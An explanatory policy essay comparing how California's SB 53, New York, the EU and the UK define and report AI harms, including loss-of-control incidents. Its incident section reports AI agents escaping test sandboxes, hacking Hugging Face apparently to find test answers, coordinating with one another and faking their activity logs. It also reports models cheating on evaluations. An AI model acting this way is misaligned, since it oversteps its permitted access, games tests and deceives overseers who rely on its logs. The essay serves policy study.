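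A San Francisco court is handling many of the California suits together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight cases described in the request to coordinate them, including five wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits by December 2026. The parties still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service outside product liability law. If it is a product, the families can win some claims without proving that OpenAI was careless, but they must still prove causation.

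Even if every family won, the deaths would not add up to a catastrophe under SB 53. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in a year, each after a different series of conversations. The total would be four times the casualty threshold, but each incident would involve one death. Lawyers could argue that a single faulty update caused all 200, much as General Electric tried to group its asbestos claims. The statute's wording makes that argument difficult, because the single incident must involve the model "doing" one of the listed things, and the developer made the update.

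SB 53's list of pathways is a further obstacle. Four of the California suits allege that ChatGPT's conduct amounted to aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of them also alleges manslaughter, but neither crime is on the list. New York's June 2025 text might have covered such deaths. Its broader range of crimes included aiding and abetting, and it did not require a single incident, so 100 separate deaths could in principle have counted as one critical harm. Lawyers would still have had to establish that the chatbot's conduct met the definition of a crime and, perhaps, that the user was not an "intervening human actor". New York's amendment removed the possibility of counting these deaths.

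Shootings can kill several people at once, but usually far fewer than 50. The deadliest in Canada, in Nova Scotia in 2020, killed 22. A shooting planned and carried out by a person would also normally fall outside SB 53's pathways, whatever advice a chatbot gave. OpenAI faces suits over one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argued in November 2026 that the law should not hold it to a psychotherapist's duty to warn of a patient's threats.

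Eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The suits mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety about harmful products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The complaints cite suicides and violence as examples, but a state can try to prove that OpenAI misled the public without showing that any particular person would otherwise have lived.

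## What if a model escapes control and nobody is hurt?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was physically hurt and the known financial loss was limited, so the break-in ranks below a large warehouse fire when measured by deaths and dollars. Many people in the field took it far more seriously, because similar agents with a different target could have done much more damage.

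Legislators can define loss of control by magnitude, so that an escape counts only if it hurts people or destroys enough property. They can also use an event-type trigger, which obliges a developer to act because of what its model did, regardless of the harm. California's SB 53 relies mostly on magnitude, and the break-in was an early test of that choice.

### What California makes developers report

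Loss of control appears twice in SB 53. Evading the control of a developer or user is one of the three pathways to catastrophic risk, but only where more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, could follow. The Act also makes developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the enacted text, which AGORA archives, an incident qualifies if:

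- someone copies, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

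Press accounts of the reporting duty tend to leave out deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a duty to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it in much the same way.

A developer has to report a loss-of-control incident if it injures even one person, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. If an escaped model interfered with a warehouse robot and the robot broke a technician's wrist, the developer would have to report it. If the model instead destroyed $900 million of data and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer.

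The Act's faster deadline for emergencies has the same gap. A developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a model that is still out of control and hasn't yet hurt anyone may not count as a critical safety incident, even though that is when a warning within 24 hours would help most.

Deception is the only event-type trigger on California's list, and even that trigger depends on the harm figures, because its wording includes "catastrophic risk". The developer doesn't have to put a value on any damage the model did, but it must judge whether the deception shows a materially higher chance of an event that exceeds those figures. The Act again leaves "materially" undefined.

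The state might also learn of an escape, though more slowly, through regular reports. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A company that took an escape seriously would presumably mention it in a summary, but the Act doesn't require summaries to describe particular events.

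### How harm became a condition

Earlier bills relied much more on event types. New York's legislators copied the list of safety incidents in the vetoed SB 1047 almost word for word into the RAISE Act, which they passed in June 2025. The New York State Senate's text covered a model acting on its own in ways no user requested, the theft or escape of model weights, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use. Any of these counted as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and developers had 72 hours to report it.

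California's July 2025 draft of SB 53 also required reports of stolen or altered model weights even if nobody was hurt. On 5 September, according to the San Francisco Public Press, legislators added the condition that somebody be hurt or killed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns" and says the amendments limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

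Few people had a chance to object in public. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the bill went back to the committee on 8 September and passed there three days later by 12 votes to 1. At that hearing the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

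The new condition is hardest to defend for stolen weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called such a theft a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. Under the enacted wording, the theft becomes reportable only after someone is injured, and by then the thief may have had months to copy the weights and pass them on.

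The Act's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that leads to property damage or loss. One could argue that the stolen weights are themselves lost property, so nearly every theft would count, though the developer still has its own copy. The wider definition creates no duty to report and mainly affects which safety employees the chapter protects.

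The New York State Senate's 2026 amendment replaces the state's own list of event types with California's four categories but keeps the 72-hour deadline. Illinois uses the same four categories. New York's June 2025 text could have required a report if a thief had copied a model's weights and hurt no one, but none of the three states' laws now requires one.

### Definitions that don't wait for casualties

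US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went much further in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. It would have developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" by listing behaviours such as acting against instructions, breaking operators' rules, working outside the intended scope, and subverting oversight or shutdown. Only the last item in the bill's list, a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm.

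Read literally, that list covers a shop's chatbot that grants a refund against its instructions. Legislators could limit the definition to certain systems or to serious breaches, but they would then have to define "serious", and the obvious definitions involve harm.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chatbot falls outside this definition because the shop can switch it off. A much more dangerous system might also fall outside it if its developer could have switched it off but didn't notice what it was doing. The Code uses this definition to select risks that companies must assess in advance, and separate provisions cover the reporting of serious incidents.

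These definitions differ mainly on whether disobedience is enough or people must also be unable to correct it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the policy institute RAND, falls in between. It describes human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the consequences need only be potentially catastrophic, an incident can qualify before any catastrophe occurs.

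In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, uses three categories instead of a single cutoff. It separates deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control by how severe the outcome is and how long it lasts. The Hugging Face break-in, which ended within days and did limited damage, would probably be a deviation. This approach sensibly separates small failures from irreversible ones, but because it grades outcomes, it would rank a harmless escape near the bottom even if people had only narrowly avoided something worse.

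### The 2026 incidents

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to an isolated environment. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. Mission Local, citing an investigation by METR, reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

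At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, were less certain. They agreed the three categories requiring harm did not apply. On deception, they noted in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the hardest condition to meet would be a material increase in catastrophic risk, because the damage fell so far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

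Arnold and Llerena also doubted that the exclusion for tests applied. KQED, however, says the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording favours Arnold and Llerena, because it excludes only a test designed to bring out the deception itself, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

METR's findings, published in late August, more than two weeks after Snow gave his answer, strengthened the case for a report. According to Mission Local, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a clear way to subvert a developer's monitoring. It remains open whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents had attacked a real company without supervision and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the Act's pathways, but a developer could reply that causing $1 billion in damage would take much more. Even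 so, the question is closer than Snow's statement suggests.

His statement also doesn't settle whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Developers submit these reports through a confidential state channel, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the Act exempts the reports from public-records requests. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, which may or may not have included filing a report. Members of the public can also submit reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one, but the same definition would have applied. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

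The state sued OpenAI in November despite the lack of a clear reporting duty. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). A lawsuit can bring facts to light, but this one came about four months after the break-in.

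Other incidents became public over the same summer. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic's Claude models got into three outside organisations. Another unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. In April, according to KQED, an early Mythos model from Anthropic escaped from an isolated system after a researcher asked it to try, and then found a way to the wider internet. Mission Local also reports disclosures by Meta and a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. It says SB 53 didn't cover those or Anthropic's incidents either.

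The table applies four tests to some of these incidents and to two invented ones. New York's law was not in force in 2026, and Congress has not passed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so those columns are hypothetical.

| Incident | SB 53: harm | SB 53: deception | RAISE, as passed June 2025 | Hawley-Blumenthal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | no | arguable | probably | yes |
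| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | no | doubtful | probably | yes |
| OpenAI model posts to GitHub | no | doubtful | arguable | yes |
| Mythos breaks out when asked, then goes further | no | doubtful | arguable | only for going further |
| Invented: thief copies weights, nobody hurt | no | no | yes | no |
| Invented: shop chatbot grants a forbidden refund | no | no | no | yes |

The stolen weights fall outside the Hawley-Blumenthal definition because a human took them and the model did nothing unusual. The RAISE text handles these cases best because it covers the theft and excludes the refund. It does this by requiring evidence of increased risk along with the event, which is also why four of the answers under it are "probably" or "arguable".

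### How nuclear regulators grade a near miss

The nuclear industry has a way to rank events in which safeguards failed but nobody was hurt. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. It runs from 0, for events with no safety significance, to 7, the level of the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. Officials rate an event on harm to people and the environment, damage to radiation barriers inside the plant, and loss of "defence in depth", the layers of protection against an accident. The highest of these ratings becomes the event's level.

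In 1989, a fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain disabled several safety systems. No radioactive material escaped, but the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates the fire 3, a "serious incident". An event in which radiation burns a worker can also rate 3, so INES places failed safeguards and injuries on the same scale without putting a monetary value on either. A near miss always rates below a fatal radiation accident, because failed safeguards alone can't rate above 3 and a death from radiation rates at least 4.

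For facilities other than operating power reactors, the scale's manual derives the rating for lost protection from the worst level the event could have reached and the number of independent safety layers still working:

| Safety layers left | Worst case: levels 5 to 7 | Worst case: levels 3 or 4 | Worst case: levels 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
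| 1 or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Officials can add one level if the event exposed a deeper problem, such as a poor safety culture, but the cap of 3 still applies.

Suppose a regulator built a similar scale for AI and judged that agents able to break into outside companies could, at worst, cause an accident at level 5 or above. If the victim's own defences were the only layer of protection left in the Hugging Face attack, it would rate 3. If two layers remained to prevent serious damage from the GitHub post, that incident would rate 2. The regulator could then investigate the first immediately and ask only for a short account of the second, without having to work out what either incident cost.

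The comparison with nuclear accidents is weakest where it assumes that the layers of protection are independent. An AI agent that has defeated one safeguard may be able to use the same skill to defeat the next, which a corroded pipe can't do. Three layers of software might then protect little better than one, so counting layers would make the incident look safer than it was. The worst case is also harder to estimate for AI than for a reactor, whose fuel and surroundings are known. Even nuclear regulators can be badly wrong at first. Japan's regulator rated Fukushima at 4 soon after the accident began and raised it to 7 a month later.

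A scale like this also needs a unit of harm, since someone has to decide what counts as a worst case at level 5. But that judgment can be rough, because each column covers a wide range of outcomes, and nobody has to repeat it for every incident.

### Would event types give regulators better warning?

If escapes are common and catastrophes rare, regulators would learn much more from reporting rules based on the type of event than from rules based on the harm caused. Suppose that developers have 20 escapes a year and one escape in 200 leads to a catastrophe. Over ten years, a rule triggered only by catastrophes would produce one report on average, while a rule triggered by any escape would produce 200. Those reports would be useful only if minor escapes have some of the same causes as disastrous ones. The Hugging Face attack suggests that they can, because poor isolation and late detection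 would also have mattered if the target had been more dangerous.

This fits the stated purpose of SB 53 better than a harm trigger does. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing the Act by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that the Act is meant to generate evidence about risks before policymakers commit to stricter rules. Arnold and Llerena point out that the public would already know about mass casualties, so a rule that requires a report only after them adds little evidence. They also object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it, so the law requires the findings before the report.

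Event-type rules have their own problems. One is the volume of reports. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and break a rule in one of every 10,000, a definition as broad as Hawley and Blumenthal's would cover 100 incidents a day, or 36,500 a year. A small state office could easily miss the important one. The companies that monitor their models most closely would also report the most incidents and look the least safe, which would give them a reason to monitor them less.

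Vagueness is harder to solve. "Deception" seems to require an intention to mislead, and it's unclear how to establish that for a model. Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient but not necessary grounds for a report. They would add events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced biological or cyber abilities, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Because these terms are also fairly loose, Arnold and Llerena want an agency with the power to refine them as evidence accumulates.

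To limit the burden, they suggest requiring full details for a narrow range of serious incidents and only brief notices for a wider range, perhaps combined in a periodic, anonymised report. This answers much of the objection about volume, but it requires a way to sort incidents by seriousness. An INES-style rating would suit that better than a casualty count, which is zero for nearly all of them.

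In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a much narrower change, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would be easier to apply than "loss of control", and it would cover the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Anthropic's models. It would probably leave out the GitHub post, and it would not cover a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. OpenAI asked separately for stronger protection against models that get around internal security controls.

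Governor Newsom has favoured broader reporting. In September he ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters. In November his expert panel recommended expanding incident reporting and shortening the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Late that month Newsom was still urging legislators to act before he left office, though KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) quotes him as confident that his successor's administration and the legislature would otherwise complete the work some months later. If legislators adopt the new deadline without widening the definition of a critical safety incident, an escape that hurts nobody will usually still have no reporting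 deadline.

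## How can violated rights and damaged public knowledge be weighed against deaths?

Investigators could date the Hugging Face break-in and read the agents' logs, but some harms cause no casualties or financial loss and often have no clear date. A government could have a model read every citizen's private messages for ten years without injuring anyone or costing anyone money. That surveillance would then count as zero harm under California's figures, as would the invented election campaign (C).

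Discrimination often costs its victims money, but the money is only part of the harm. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites the Dutch welfare fraud case, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits after relying on a risk prediction system. The families lost money and were treated unequally. Even if the government had repaid all the money with interest, it would still have treated innocent people as suspects.

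Damage to public knowledge often has no identifiable victims, unlike surveillance and discrimination. The risks Saeri and colleagues put to their experts included "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised misinformation shows people only what fits their existing beliefs and weakens social cohesion and politics. Those people may feel well informed and have no reason to complain. A single voter also can't show that a covert campaign harmed her, because her candidate might have lost anyway.

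Each of these harms can be measured in its own units, such as people watched, applicants wrongly refused or votes changed. Readers can use those units to compare the size of two surveillance programmes, but not to judge whether either is worse than 60 deaths. Regulators and researchers have tried listing such harms beside deaths without converting them, matching them to deaths at each level of severity, and pricing them.

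### A list without an exchange rate

The European Union's AI Act uses a list. Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
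- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident sets no numerical thresholds. A single death qualifies, and so does a breach of rights that causes no injury or financial loss. The word "serious" applies to harm to health, property and the environment but not to the breach of rights. Under a literal reading, a hiring program that unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her religion causes a serious incident, while one that loses a company a few hundred euros does not.

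Freshfields distinguishes two reporting duties under the Act. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, while a separate duty requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to inform the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 also covers "widespread infringements", meaning breaches of EU law that cross borders and harm, or are likely to harm, people's collective interests. This category comes closer to covering harms to the public as a whole, but it still requires a breach of law.

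For general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a separate deadline for each kind of harm, counted from when a signatory company learns that its model was involved. Companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
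|---|---|
| serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| a death | 10 days |
| serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

These deadlines make more sense as an order of urgency than as a ranking of how bad the harms are. As a ranking, they would make a disrupted power grid worse than a death, and a death only somewhat worse than a breach of rights. When one power company is attacked, an early warning may let others disconnect their systems, but reporting a death sooner can't reverse it. The deadlines also don't depend on how many people are harmed, since a company has ten days to report whether its model led to one death or 500.

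The list is questionable for rights even as an order of urgency. Suppose a benefits agency's model unlawfully refuses 2,000 claims a day. By the 15-day reporting deadline, it will have refused 30,000 unless someone stops it. Or suppose a company discovers an unlawful influence campaign ten days before an election. It could meet the deadline by reporting the campaign to the AI Office five days after the vote. A shorter deadline for violations that are continuing or that occur close to a vote would fit these cases better.

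The Code is much broader than California's law in other respects. It covers indirect causes, and a company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. If a chatbot contributed to 200 separate suicides, its developer would have to report them all, though it could combine similar cases that fell close together. SB 53 would not add those deaths together. Under the Code's wording, the Hugging Face attack would also have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company must report within five days even if no one is hurt.

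The list covers damage to public knowledge less well. An influence campaign qualifies if it breaks a law that protects voters' rights, but if several popular chatbots confidently repeat the same lawful falsehood to millions of people, there may be no breach to report, even though public knowledge suffers. The list also doesn't help officials set priorities. If the AI Office receives reports of a death and of mass surveillance at the same time, it still has to decide which to investigate first. The Code asks companies to match their effort to an incident's severity, but its deadlines don't indicate how severe an incident is.

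### Scoring outrage beside deaths

British officials compare unlike harms by giving each a score. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of an internal assessment of the country's most serious risks. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, leaving out highly unlikely extremes, and estimate its impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, they score each dimension from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one. The behavioural dimension includes public outrage.

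The overall scale is logarithmic, so each step up is a multiple of the harm below it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact in the 2026 register means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The invented pathogen release, with 60 deaths, would therefore rate no higher than moderate for deaths, while the $4 billion cyberattack would rate above moderate for cost. Dividing the moderate cost by 200 deaths gives between £500,000 and £5 million per death, well below the $20 million that SB 53 implies.

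How officials combine the scores can matter more than the scores themselves. An earlier edition of the register, the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, averaged five scores: deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact, which included loss of confidence. If the influence campaign scored 5 for psychological impact and 0 for everything else, its average would be 1, the same as for an event that scored 1 in every category. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes overall impact as driven by the most severe consequences. If officials took the highest score, the campaign would rate 5. California's either-or threshold works in a similar way but covers fewer kinds of harm.

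However, outrage is a poor measure of a secret harm. If a campaign stays hidden, nobody is outraged, so the most effective campaign could get a behavioural score of zero. Clumsy interference that journalists expose within a day might score higher, even though it changed no votes. Officials can partly correct for this because they score an imagined scenario and can assume that the public finds out. They also have help from a behavioural sciences group, which a planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists among the panels that review the assessments.

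In 2026 the register gained a separate risk on threats to democracy, so election interference can now be compared with a pandemic or a power cut. The government treats the evolving impact of AI mostly as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it by a separate method. Departments must still show how chronic risks make sudden emergencies worse. A plot to disrupt one election would fit the main scale, but a slow decline in people's ability to agree on facts would probably be assessed by the separate method, so it would have no score to compare with a pandemic's.

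The Dutch national risk assessment also places political and social disruption on the same severity levels as deaths and costs. Matched levels are attractive because officials need only judge which of a few broad levels a harm belongs on, rather than exactly how many deaths a stolen election is equivalent to.

### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

Saeri and colleagues applied matched levels to AI on a much larger scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. The experts rated 24 risks from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks.

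Each expert rated only risks within their expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. For example, an expert might put 30 points on "substantial", 40 on "severe", 10 on "catastrophic" and the remaining 20 on lower levels. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

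The severity scale covered physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Four of the ten areas show how it matched them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 | at most slight irregularities or limited misinformation | at most a contained breach of basic data |
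| 2, minor | severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression | breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4, severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover | breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
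| 5, catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule | total surveillance state |

Some of these matches are hard to accept. The scale puts an authoritarian takeover at the same level as a $100 million loss, and a leak of 1.1 million customer records at the same level as an attack that kills 100,000 people. The influence campaign would count as election interference, which the scale rates as only "minor", the same as injuries without deaths. But under toxic or malicious content, the scale gives nationwide disinformation as an example of "severe" harm. The same campaign could therefore rank above or below the 60-death pathogen release, depending on which column an expert had in mind.

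Under business as usual, the experts gave these five risks the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm in five years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
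| false information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a model's own goals. Competitive dynamics are races that push developers to release unsafe systems. Power centralization means AI concentrates wealth and control in a few hands. False information here means errors that AI systems spread unintentionally. Disinformation campaigns like the hypothetical one are deliberate, so they belong to a separate category, which also includes surveillance.

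Power centralization and false information might never cause an incident that would count under SB 53, yet the experts rated them about as severe as weapons. This is fair evidence that specialists think death and damage counts leave out something important, but weaker evidence of how much they leave out, because averaging the severity levels treats the steps between them as equal. Suppose one risk has a 50% chance of causing negligible harm and a 50% chance of killing more than a million people, while another is certain to cause between 1 and 99 casualties. Both have an average severity level of 3, although the first would kill at least 500,000 people on average.

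Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe would change the order. AI misalignment, meaning systems that act against human goals or values, had roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information, but it was not among the top five risks by average severity. False information ranks high on that measure more because of outcomes in the middle of the severity scale than because of the worst ones.

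The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. With pragmatic precautions, all 24 remained above 5%, and five remained above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks were at about 12% each, while power centralization was at about 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. These chances can't be added to get the overall chance of a catastrophe, because one disaster could involve several of the risks.

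Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the examples on the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. Raising the catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after the pilot could have done this. If an expert saw a 15% chance of losses above $10 billion but only an 8% chance of losses above $100 billion, the change would have moved their estimate below the line. The confidence interval for false information also includes 10%.

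They suggest that the levels may be mismatched, and that lasting authoritarian rule, for example, might belong beside more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. If so, the scale understates the gravest political harms by a factor of a hundred. Experts may also have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. A high score for power centralization could then partly reflect expected financial losses, and nobody can tell from the published averages how much.

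The choice of experts probably pushed the figures up. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, many of whom volunteered, and each rated the areas they knew best. Earlier research found that such specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one of them defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths, which accounts for part of the gap.

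All the experts also named the three risks that worried them most, without using the scale. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralization, and 22.1% the category of disinformation, surveillance and influence. Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%. Concern about politics and public knowledge therefore did not come only from how the researchers matched the levels. But the answers varied widely, and no risk came close to a majority.

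Ratings are hard to interpret when the scale has no category for the harm, as happened with AI systems' own welfare. None of the ten areas covered it, so the experts had to adapt the human rights column, and several said their low ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warned readers not to take them as a sign that the risk is unimportant. The scale also had no column for animals.

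Vei and colleagues try to avoid setting arbitrary distances between severity levels by using only the order of the levels. They rank the severity of harms in public records of AI incidents and measure how heavily each type of harm is concentrated at particular levels. They find that political and physical harms are the most concentrated and call for urgent action on both. They also report that curators of one incident database often rate the same incident differently, which gives some support to their doubts about precise scores. But somebody still has to decide the order, and the order alone can't show whether preventing one rigged election is worth more than preventing ten deaths or ten thousand.

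### What would it mean to price confidence in the state?

Switzerland's civil-protection method goes further and assigns a monetary value to several kinds of damage, including loss of confidence in the state. Officials can then add up all the harm in a scenario and compare it with the cost of preventing it. But confidence in the state has no market price, so deciding its value is the hardest judgment, and the monetary figures hide it.

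Researchers could set a price by asking people what they would pay, as economists do for the value of a statistical life. That method works best for risks that people can imagine paying to avoid, such as a small chance of dying. A voter who knows that her ballot will almost certainly not decide an election might pay very little to protect it, even though she would be appalled to lose elections altogether. Her answer would mostly reflect her own share of the benefit rather than the value of the whole system to everyone who shares it.

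Officials could instead judge how many deaths would be as bad as a crisis of confidence, then multiply that number by the value of a statistical life. At the US Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million, a crisis judged as bad as 100 deaths would be valued at $1.42 billion, and one judged as bad as 50 deaths at $710 million. Only the first would exceed California's damage figure, if such losses counted. The dollar figure adds no information to the judgment about deaths, and readers who see only that figure may not realise that anyone made such a judgment.

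A loss of public confidence is also hard to value because it isn't always bad. People who stop trusting an untrustworthy institution have become better informed. If a government secretly reads its citizens' messages, confidence may fall only when a newspaper reveals the programme. A method that measured harm by that fall would attribute all the damage to the disclosure and none to the years of surveillance before it. It would be sounder to count what the institution did, such as the number of people it watched unlawfully, and treat public confidence as a separate effect.

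### Can a right be traded at all?

Many philosophers would object to weighing rights violations against deaths, even if both could be valued perfectly. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. He contrasts this with a view that aims to minimize rights violations, and would therefore permit one violation to prevent several others. Ronald Dworkin argues in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a right must take priority over at least ordinary gains in general welfare, because there would be little point in calling it a right if any small benefit to the majority could override it.

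Suppose a government could prevent the 60-death pathogen release by having a model read everyone's private messages. An official using a common unit for both harms would estimate the loss of privacy and compare it with 60 deaths. On Nozick's view, the official should not decide by that comparison, because people's rights limit what the government may do to them even when violating those rights would reduce the total harm.

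Constraints can protect lives as well as privacy. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. Shooting down the plane might have saved many people on the ground, and the passengers might have died anyway, but the court held that the state may not treat innocent people as mere objects to save others. The conflict is therefore between counting outcomes and limiting actions, and either approach can lead to deaths.

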